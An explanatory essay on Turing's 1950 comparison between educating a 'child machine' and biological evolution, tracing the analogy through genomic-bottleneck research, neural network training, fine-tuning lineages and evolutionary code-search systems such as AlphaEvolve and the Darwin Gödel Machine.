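# Turing's comparison between educating a machine and biological evolution

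## What Turing wrote in 1950, and the ideas it rests on

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building an intelligent machine by writing a programme that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first "child machine" to be a good one. Someone would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to biological evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material (in modern terms, the genome), changes to the machine correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He hoped that an intelligent experimenter would get results sooner than evolution does.

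The paper appeared in October 1950 in *Mind*, a philosophy journal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* ranks it among the most frequently cited in modern philosophical literature. Most people know it for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing devoted nearly half the paper to nine objections and discussed education only in the seventh and last section, "Learning Machines". He opened that section by admitting he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician quoted in Jack Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), thought Turing meant the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda". *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats the paper as the successor to a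 1947 talk and a 1948 report, which have more technical detail. The comparison with evolution takes up less than one of the paper's twenty-eight pages and sketches a research method more than a theory.

### The programming problem

Turing came to the idea of the child machine by considering the labour of programming. Earlier in the paper he had predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. The computer would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (0s and 1s).

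Turing's figure of 10⁹ binary digits was a guess. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. Turing leaned towards the lower values, thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10⁹. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹. The machine then working at Manchester, his own university, held about 165,000, but he thought 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of the day. He expected the difficulty to be writing the programme, not the engineering.

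His own rate was about a thousand digits of programme a day. His handbook for a Manchester computer of the period, *Alan Turing's Manual for the Ferranti Mk. I* (transcribed in 2000), gives an idea of how little that is. One instruction on that machine took up twenty binary digits, so a thousand digits make about fifty instructions. At this pace, Turing reckoned, about sixty workers labouring steadily through the fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. He left out the multiplication, but it is easy to restore:

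1,000 digits × 60 workers × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

With 300 working days a year, the total is 9 × 10⁸. Either way, it is roughly the storage Turing thought the game would need, so the sixty workers would in effect be filling the whole store by hand. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

### The child machine and the three identifications

To find a quicker method, Turing asked how an adult mind gets to be the way it is. He named three components: the mind's initial state, say at birth, the education it has received, and other experience that nobody would describe as education. He suggested writing a programme for the initial state and letting education do the rest. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to programme. Programmers would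 save work because they would write only the mechanism, and teaching would supply the rest. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He then divided the problem into two parts, the child programme and the education process, and left out "other experience" without comment.

Part of the teaching could work by reward and punishment. The designer would build the machine so that a punishment signal made the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal made them more likely to. Turing saw that these signals carry very little information. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. The teacher would therefore need an "unemotional" channel as well, for giving the machine orders in some symbolic language.

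Laid out in steps, the whole procedure is short:

1. Write a child programme.
2. Teach it.
3. See how well it learns.
4. Try another child programme, and see whether it does better or worse.

Turing saw "an obvious connection between this process and evolution", which he set out in *Mind* as three identifications, each written with an equals sign.

| Line | Left-hand side | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
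| First | Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Second | Changes „ „ | Mutations |
| Third | Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter |

The marks in the second line are dittos, and Copeland writes it out as "Changes of the child machine". The first two lines have the machine on the left and biology on the right, while the third puts the biological term first. Because the line equates its two terms, the order doesn't change the meaning, which is that the experimenter's judgement does the job that natural selection does in nature. Diane Proudfoot's paraphrase in *Child machines* gives all three lines in the same order. Copeland reports that the typescript is lost, so we probably can't determine whether Turing or the printer reversed the third line.

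Turing then gave two reasons why "one may hope" that his process would be faster than evolution. The first is that survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", which an experimenter should be able to speed up by using intelligence. The second, which he called equally important, is that the experimenter does not have to wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of the kind of change that would fix it. Turing did not put numbers on either advantage.

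### What natural selection requires

Turing took it for granted that his readers knew how natural selection works. The modern summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. It has three conditions:

- **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
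- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment. Biologists call this a difference in fitness.
- **Inheritance.** Fitness runs in families: parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

The population changes as long as all three conditions hold, and the process stops if any one of them fails. If the individuals are all alike, there are no differences to select among. If every variant leaves the same number of offspring, the proportions of the variants stay the same, apart from chance. If offspring do not resemble their parents, one generation's gains are lost in the next. New variation comes from mutation, a change in the hereditary material that is random with respect to what the organism needs.

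Lewontin describes an experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that can carry hereditary information, into a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutant molecules, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. In 41 minutes, the ordinary type would double ten times and the mutant about twenty times. If the raw materials lasted, a mixture that began half and half would end with more than a thousand mutant molecules for every ordinary one. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Nobody has to pick out the resistant molecules, as a breeder picks out animals, because the difference in copying rates is enough to select them.

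On Lewontin's account, any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. These three conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, and they do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin points out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, provided that one strain divides faster. Because the conditions are so general, one can check a comparison between evolution and machine-building by asking what varies in a procedure for making machines, what reproduces, and what the copies inherit.

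### How a neural network learns

Later comparisons between AI and evolution concern neural networks, which do not appear in Turing's paper. A neural network is a programme that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its designers fix the plan of those calculations, called the architecture, before training begins. The calculations also contain a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them.

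LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the researchers who developed the method, explain it with a network that sorts images into categories. The network gives each category a score for an image. The right category should get the highest score, but before training it probably will not. The training programme therefore calculates the error, or loss, which is a single number for how far the scores are from the desired ones. LeCun and colleagues compare the network's weights to knobs. A typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions of them.

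The remaining problem is which way to turn each knob. For every weight, the training programme calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight went up by a tiny amount. The full list of these answers is the gradient. The programme then moves the weights in the opposite direction, as LeCun and colleagues put it, so that the error falls. In symbols, if *L* is the loss, *w* a weight and *η* a small number that sets the size of the step, the rule is

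new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A toy case with one weight shows the rule at work. Let the loss be (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3, and start at *w* = 5 with *η* = 0.1. The loss is 4 and the slope is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, so the weight moves to 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 and the loss drops to 2.56. At 4.6 the slope is 3.2, the weight moves to 4.28, and the loss drops to about 1.64. The steps shrink as the weight closes in on 3. A real network does the same for all its weights at once, over and over, on a large collection of examples. This is gradient descent.

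Language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through such training in stages. In the first and longest, pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Developers then refine it in post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from this later stage.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Turing's procedure has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a given design learns, through lessons for a child machine or steps of gradient descent for a neural network. The outer loop changes the design. Each pass through the outer loop includes a full run of the inner loop, because a design has to do some learning before anyone can judge how well it learns.

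An early programme illustrates the division. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger ran a "shopping programme" on EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge, and described it as a child machine. According to Proudfoot, the programme searched a small simulated world for goods and learned which shops stocked what. When Oettinger later sent it for an item, it could go directly to the right shop. This learning is the inner loop. If Oettinger had then rewritten the programme to learn faster, and run the new version to compare the two, he would have completed one cycle of the outer loop.

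The three identifications describe the outer loop, in which the experimenter tries one child machine after another. Turing has just described that procedure when he introduces the identifications with the words "this process". The structure of the child machine exists before the first lesson. The experimenter judges how well a machine learns, so the judgement comes after the lessons. None of the identifications covers education itself, although it is half of the plan.

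The second line is the only one that leaves any room for doubt. Teaching changes a machine too, and a reader could take "changes" to cover what the machine learns. The rest of the paragraph counts against this. There the experimenter traces a weakness to its cause and thinks of "the kind of mutation which will improve it", which is a designer's work and not a teacher's. Two pages later Turing writes of the education of a machine that starts from a "child-machine of well-tried design", so the trials come first and produce the design. (Near the end of the section he does compare learning itself with evolution, as two kinds of random search, but that is a separate remark.)

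Developers of neural networks work in both loops as well.

| | Turing's plan | A neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | The experimenter tries one child machine after another | Designers try one architecture or training method after another |
| Inner loop | A teacher educates one machine | Gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network |

On Turing's list, evolution belongs in the first row. Many later writers liken gradient descent to natural selection, which puts evolution in the second.

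## Hereditary material: the structure of the child machine

Turing's first identification equates the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, but he never defined "structure". The simplest reading is that it covers everything in the machine before the first lesson. Nobody could pick this out by inspecting the computer's store, because the programme and whatever the machine learns are both rows of digits, differing only in when and how they got there. Turing acknowledged the similarity in a bracket after comparing the child's brain to a notebook, where he wrote that mechanism and writing are "almost synonymous" for his purposes.

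A few pages later Turing drew the line differently. A machine's rules of operation are supposed to describe completely how it will react, whatever its history, so it seems that learning could not change them. Turing answered that learning changes only rules of a "less pretentious kind", which are valid temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Presumably the permanent rules are like the Constitution and the changeable ones are like ordinary laws. On this reading, "structure" would mean only the permanent rules.

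The two readings differ on anything a machine starts with and can later overwrite, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The comparison with heredity favours the wider reading, since animals are born with many traits that experience can alter.

### A notebook or a logician

Turing compared the child's brain to a mostly blank notebook, but he acknowledged that "opinions may vary" about how complex a child machine should be. A designer could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. In the second case, definitions and propositions would fill much of the machine's memory before teaching began. Each proposition would have a status, such as established fact, conjecture, proven theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be imperatives, which the machine would carry out as soon as it classed them as well established.

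In Turing's example, a teacher tells the machine "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher said so. If it has also stored the statement that everything the teacher says is true, it can derive the imperative and start the homework. Other imperatives would govern which rule of logic to apply next. Logic permits a very large number of steps at each stage, and Turing thought that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. The machine might work out some of these imperatives itself, so even the logical machine would not inherit everything it needed.

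Writing all this logic would take some of the labour that the child machine was meant to save. Turing left the choice open in 1950, although he had taken a clearer view of humans two years earlier.

### Few genes, and a wolf

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing proposed that a human infant's cortex (the brain's outer layer) is an "unorganised machine", which Proudfoot describes as largely random in its construction. The simplest kind, the A-type, is a randomly connected network of identical units. According to *Unorganized machines and the brain*, each unit has two inputs and performs one elementary logical operation. Training then organises the network.

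Turing found this picture "very satisfactory from the point of view of evolution and genetics", because producing such a network would not take a very complex system of genes. Building a random network requires only a description of a single unit and an instruction to make many of them and connect them at random, without the list of connections that a particular circuit would need.

Turing used a thought experiment to explain why intelligent species are not common, even if a human cortex requires so few genes. He imagined a wolf that acquired a human cortex by mutation, and saw little reason to think it would have any selective advantage, because a cortex is almost useless if nobody organises it. The cortex might begin to give wolves an advantage if they already had some parrot-like speech and the mutation had by chance spread through a small community, because they could then pass information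 from one generation to the next. Turing called all this rather speculative.

If Turing was right, a structure's value depends on the teaching that goes with it, and an untaught machine of excellent design would look as useless as the wolf's cortex. The wolf example also introduces a second channel of inheritance, because genes pass on the cortex while the community passes on what goes into it. Sterrett (2012), in *Bringing Up Turing's 'Child-Machine'*, observes that Turing's 1948 analogy starts from the human brain and widens to "the human community as a whole". The three identifications of 1950 don't include the community, although the teacher fills part of its role.

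### Counting the bits

Turing could not check his argument against the size of the genome, because nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, does the calculation. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 10³ connections, or synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about

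10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more. His figures give a factor of about 600,000, slightly less than that. *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits, which lowers the factor to about 17,000. Either way, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck".

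A genome can hold enough information to specify every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of all possible connections between them would take at most 9 × 10⁴ bits, not counting the strength of each connection. The worm's genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits.

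So Turing was right that human genes do not specify each connection in the cortex. The size of the genome gives much less support to his hope that a child's brain would be easy to programme. Its six billion bits are six times the storage he thought an adult machine would need to play the imitation game. At the pace he assumed, his sixty programmers would need 100,000 days, or about 270 years, to write that much. Six billion bits is an upper limit on the genetic information for the brain, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body, and *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every part of it matters to the brain. Still, that limit is high enough to allow for a great deal of inherited mechanism.

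### How much is innate

Zador argues that animals rely heavily on innate structure. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. He concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning contributes little to it.

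His evolutionary reason is that learning takes time, and young animals may not have it. A species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to reach the same adult level, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher adult level, for instance because the surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

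Humans are a difficult case for Zador, who admits that we may spend more time learning than any other animal. The deer mice do not refute Turing, because he was writing about humans. They do show that a small genome is compatible with elaborate innate behaviour, so the argument that few genes imply a blank sheet is weaker than it looks. Zador thinks humans combine innate ability with learning. Babies, for example, can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn which face belongs to whom.

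Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested how much of a network's ability can be passed on through a genome much smaller than the network itself. Their main network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. A set of tiny networks, with 1,973 adjustable numbers in total, served as the genome. Given the labels of two neurons, a tiny network returned the strength of the connection between them, so the set could generate all the starting weights of the main network. In each of 500 cycles, the researchers trained the main network briefly, adjusted the genome to reproduce the trained weights as closely as possible, and generated a new main network from it.

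The resulting network classified 94% of unfamiliar digits correctly before any training of its own. Random starting weights give 10%, and full training gives about 98%. A "genome" of only 613 numbers still gave 79%. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of network on two other tasks, where the compressed wiring performed as well as wiring trained directly.

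These compressions are modest beside the brain's. The 1,973 numbers encode about 322 times as many, and the group reached a ratio of about 3,500 in a simple video game. A network that starts out performing better also does not necessarily learn faster. When the group moved on to colour photographs, the compressed network started well ahead of a random one but then improved at the same rate. A "genome" made from digits slowed the network down in learning to recognise clothing. Transfer worked better from photographs to house numbers, where the compressed version did as well as a copy of all the original weights with 92 times fewer numbers. Turing wanted his experimenter to see how well a machine *learns*, and by that measure an inherited head start matters little unless it carries over to new lessons.

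### The counterpart in a language model

Hereditary material includes both ready-made abilities and the means of acquiring more. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the human genome as containing both our innate expectations and the learning mechanisms we use throughout life. A present-day language model has four things in place before training starts.

| Part | What it settles | Does training change it? |
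|---|---|---|
| Architecture | How the calculations connect | No |
| Learning rule | How the weights move in response to an error | No |
| Training objective | What counts as an error | No, although developers change it between stages |
| Starting weights | Where the learning begins | Yes |

A network's architecture is the clearest match for hereditary material. Zador's example is the convolutional network used in image recognition, whose wiring exploits the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture. He would expect evolution to supply a constraint like this in an animal. The learning rule also fits, because Turing's child machine is built to respond to reward and punishment.

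The training objective is harder to classify as hereditary material or education. In Turing's plan, the teacher decides what to reward, so the objective is part of the education. In animals, heredity determines much of what is pleasant or painful. A language model is more like an animal in this respect, because its designers fix the measure of error before training.

Developers usually set the starting weights at random, as Shuvaev and colleagues note. A large model may have many billions of them, but a few lines of code can generate them all, and they contain no information about language. They correspond to the blank sheets in Turing's notebook analogy. Unless one treats pretraining as a stand-in for evolution, a language model trained from scratch fits that analogy better than a human baby does.

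### When education is inherited

In Turing's procedure, the experimenter can reuse a good design in the next machine but must educate that machine from the beginning. Genes work in much the same way, since a child does not inherit its parents' knowledge of French. The view that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life is called Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Computers could inherit in this way, because copying a taught machine is as easy as copying an untaught one, but Turing does not raise the possibility in his account of the child machine.

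Developers now often take the trained weights of an earlier model and continue training from there, which is called fine-tuning. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and drew family trees linking each fine-tuned model to its parent. Models in the same family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders. This evidence comes from metadata and developers' descriptions of their models, so it concerns traits like licences and supported languages more than tested behaviour. But the mechanism of inheritance is not in doubt, because a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights. Zador points out how much this differs from biology, where everything has to pass through the genome. A network that starts from another's weights can receive the entire table of connections.

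Another method, distillation, trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier one, so the new model learns the older one's habits from examples instead of inheriting its weights. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unwanted habit that seems to have been passed on through model outputs. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. The company traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The reward used in training to encourage that personality had favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

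The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI attributes this partly to developers reusing a model's answers as training examples, which can reinforce a rewarded quirk. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in its fine-tuning data.

This is good evidence that an acquired trait can recur from one model to the next, but it is unclear whether the later model inherited the trait from the earlier one. OpenAI does not identify the model that wrote those examples. GPT-5.5 also began training before anyone had found the cause, so it may have learned the habit independently from the same reward.

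Inheritance through text is more like Turing's talking wolves, who could pass on what they had learned, than like genes. It also makes child machines harder for the experimenter to compare. If a new child machine starts with an older one's weights, or learns from an older one's answers, it may do better because of the education it inherited, so the experimenter can't credit the improvement to the new machine's design.

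## Mutation: random changes and changes made for a reason

Turing's second identification equates changes to the child machine with mutations, but his experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations". The size of this advantage depends on the meaning of "random", a word biologists use in a narrow sense.

A mutation is random, in the evolutionary sense, if it is no more likely to occur when the organism would benefit from it than when it would not. This does not make all mutations equally likely. Some parts of a genome mutate more often than others. Radiation raises the rate, but it produces harmful mutations along with useful ones and does not favour those the organism needs. In Lewontin's test-tube example, the mutation that made RNA resistant to the chemical was random if the same copying error was just as likely without the chemical. The chemical would then have affected only how quickly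 the resistant molecules took over.

A designer who sees that a machine needs something becomes more likely to add it, so a designer's changes are not random in this sense.

### Tracing a weakness to its cause

Turing's experimenter can do better than chance in this way only if he can see a weakness and find its cause, and someone knows a change that removes that cause. Suppose a child machine learns ten words and then makes no more progress. Its memory may be full, each new word may be overwriting an old one, or the teacher's rewards may be arriving too late. Each cause calls for a different change, and an experimenter who picks the wrong change may do little better than someone who alters the machine at random.

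Knowing the cause of a weakness does not guarantee that a researcher can fix it. Neural networks are prone to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network overwrites its old skills as it learns new ones. The cause is fairly clear, but Clune (2019) reports in *AI-GAs* that his own group had solved the problem completely only for small networks and simple tasks.

Turing's account of learning machines makes diagnosing weaknesses look harder than his comparison with evolution suggests. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The experimenter is better placed than the teacher because he designed the child machine, but he sees the design's weaknesses only after teaching has changed the machine. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance would be greatest late in the education, when some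 of those weaknesses may first appear.

The experimenter can get around part of this problem by changing one piece of the design, giving the new machine the same lessons, and comparing the two. If the weakness disappears, that piece probably contributed to it. But testing each guess requires educating a machine from the beginning. Turing did not think that success always required a diagnosis. Earlier in the paper, he had wanted to allow for machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because the builders' method was "largely experimental".

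### A change that worked without an explanation

Designers of neural networks often work in this experimental way. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One part of a Transformer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second table, *W₂*:

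max(*xW*, 0) *W₂*

Shazeer added a third table, *V*, and used its results to multiply the first set, number by number:

(max(*xW*, 0) ⊗ *xV*) *W₂*

If a number in *xW* is 2 and its partner in *xV* is 3, their product, 6, goes on to *W₂*. If the number in *xW* is −1, it becomes 0, so the product is 0 whatever the partner's value. The number in *xW* therefore works like a gate. Shazeer tried five gated versions, which treat *xW* in different ways, and shrank the tables so that every network had the same number of weights and needed the same amount of computation.

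After full training, the five gated versions had losses between 1.633 and 1.663, while three ungated ones had losses between 1.677 and 1.683. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because in shorter runs the best gated version had a loss 0.055 lower than the standard design's, and repeated runs of either design varied by only about 0.005.

Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement and attributed it, "as all else, to divine benevolence". The gain held up when *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) re-tested it. The best gated version reached a loss of 1.807, against 1.865 for the plain Transformer. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that SwiGLU, one of Shazeer's versions, was the most widely used in recent language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026)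 proposed an explanation, but still described the theoretical reasons for the success of these units as "poorly understood".

Shazeer's changes were not random either. Researchers had used gates in other neural networks since the 1990s, partly to make training easier, so a gate was reasonable to try. But he did not name any fault in the Transformer that a gate would fix. He made an informed guess and ran trials to see whether it worked. Turing's contrast between random and diagnosed changes leaves out this possibility. Such guesses often fail. In the 2021 re-test, two other replacements for the same step, ELU and SeLU, raised the loss to 1.942 and 1.967.

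### Evolution on computers

Other early researchers used random mutation itself. Taylor, Dorin and Korb (2015), in *Digital Genesis*, report that the idea of evolution on a computer may have arisen independently as many as ten times in the 1940s and 1950s. They include Turing in this history and treat his brief remark about experiments with a child machine as a first practical attempt. But Turing mentioned only one machine, and he applied the word "unorthodox" to his teaching method. The experiments therefore seem to have belonged to the inner loop, with no mutation from one machine to the next.

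Nils Aall Barricelli carried out the first substantial experiments at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton between 1953 and 1956. He set up a row of cells in which each cell's next state depended on the states of certain neighbours. Some groups of states began to copy themselves, exchange material and live as parasites, without anyone scoring them. In later work, he made groups competing for the same space play a simple game, and the winner reproduced.

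From the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, most researchers in the field used evolution as a tool for finding good solutions to problems. The best-known method from this period is the genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of symbols. The programme rates each candidate with a scoring rule, makes more copies of the better ones, and alters the copies at random or combines parts of two. Once a person has written the scoring rule, the computer judges the candidates in the experimenter's place. The changes do not depend on what would improve a candidate, so the method has no equivalent of tracing a weakness to its cause.

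In 2019 Clune proposed handing much more of the outer loop to computers. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then somebody has to combine dozens or hundreds of them. One of his objections is that with so many complex parts interacting, it is very hard to tell which one needs changing. Clune would have algorithms search for the architecture, the learning rule and even the lessons, so they would take over the work of Turing's teacher as well as the experimenter's.

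One of his main arguments is that this approach has already worked once, when evolution produced the human mind, although he concedes that it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". He also points to image recognition, where a search algorithm had designed the best network on a leading benchmark. Such successes do not always carry over to other settings. In the 2021 re-test, the Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, had a loss of 1.890, slightly worse than the plain Transformer's 1.865, though it used about an eighth less computation.

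### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes are a poor way to improve a computer programme, since one wrong character can stop it from running. Researchers who evolved programmes used to hand-write the rules for altering them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a particular field. A language model trained on large amounts of code can propose the changes instead. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes models in this role as "intelligent mutation operators".

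AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, repeats a short cycle:

1. A person supplies a starting programme, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks one programme from its database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programmes and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
4. The model writes an edit, which consists of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
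5. The system makes the edit, runs the new programme, and applies the test.
6. The new programme enters the database with its score, and the cycle returns to step 2.

In one example from Novikov and colleagues, the programme being improved trains an image classifier. The language model's answer first gives a reason for the change: the current network has only three blocks of layers, and a larger one could learn more complex features. It then gives the code for more blocks. This looks very much like the diagnosis Turing had in mind. But the test measures only whether the new programme does better, so a good change survives as easily with a mistaken explanation as with a correct one.

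AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method that also extends to larger matrices, which dated from 1969. The starting programme used gradient descent to search for such procedures. Across 15 mutations, the language models changed its loss function, its starting values and how it updated those values at each step. AlphaEvolve was therefore running an outer search for better programmes, each of which ran an inner search for multiplication procedures.

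On more than 50 other mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system in designing its next AI chips, although this is the developer's own account.

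To test whether the evolutionary part mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the language models the same starting programme every time, so that no change could build on an earlier one. Results on the two problems they tested were clearly worse. These results were also worse when they left the background information out of the prompt.

### An agent that diagnoses itself

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a separate step for diagnosis. The system is named partly after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical machine that would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

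The system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and a way of working. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the code changes. The system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent reviews the records of its own test results, proposes one improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

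After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had, for example, developed better tools for editing files and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The changes also helped a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one.

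Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents did not modify themselves, and progress soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always built on the latest agent, so a bad change held back later agents. Both did worse than the full system. Neither version replaced diagnosis with undirected changes, so the comparison does not show how much the agents gained from diagnosing their own failures.

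Turing's experimenter had two jobs, proposing changes and judging the results. The table shows who or what does each of them.

| Method | Proposes changes | Judges results |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's plan | The experimenter | The experimenter |
| Genetic algorithm | Chance | A scoring rule that people write |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models | A test that the user writes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent, after studying its own results | A benchmark that the researchers choose |

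Both 2025 systems automate the first job but only part of the second, because people still decide what the test measures. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens AlphaEvolve's test to a "fitness function" and notes that the user typically provides it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

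People also set the rule for choosing parents in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a different rule that takes into account how all of an agent's descendants perform, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### Comparison with repeated sampling

A language model might find good programmes without evolution, just by making many attempts. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple methods. The first asks a model for many separate programmes and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of earlier programmes that ran successfully, whatever their scores.

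AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The budget for each method was $20 per problem. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The comparison is rough because they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

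Sampling in rounds also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, but it fell far short on another, which was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve fitted 593, while both simple methods fitted 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. The sphere problem was also one of the two on which Novikov and colleagues had found that evolution helped.

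Separate sampling involves no diagnosis, because the model is not given any earlier attempt. Its proposals are informed guesses, like Shazeer's gates. They are competitive with a far more elaborate system, which suggests that much of a language model's advantage over random mutation comes from its existing knowledge of programming and mathematics. Feedback seems to matter more in machine-learning competitions, where separate sampling matched or beat a specialised system called AIDE in only two contests out of ten, while sampling in rounds did so in six.

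Gideoni and colleagues also tested three automated methods for designing agents, including ShinkaEvolve and separate sampling. All three chose agents that did worse on new mathematics questions than a simple design that asks a model several times and takes the most common answer. The tests used to choose the agents were so noisy that the winners were often just lucky. Such noise probably cannot explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench, because the standard error of a score near 50% on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, and the improvement carried over to other language models.

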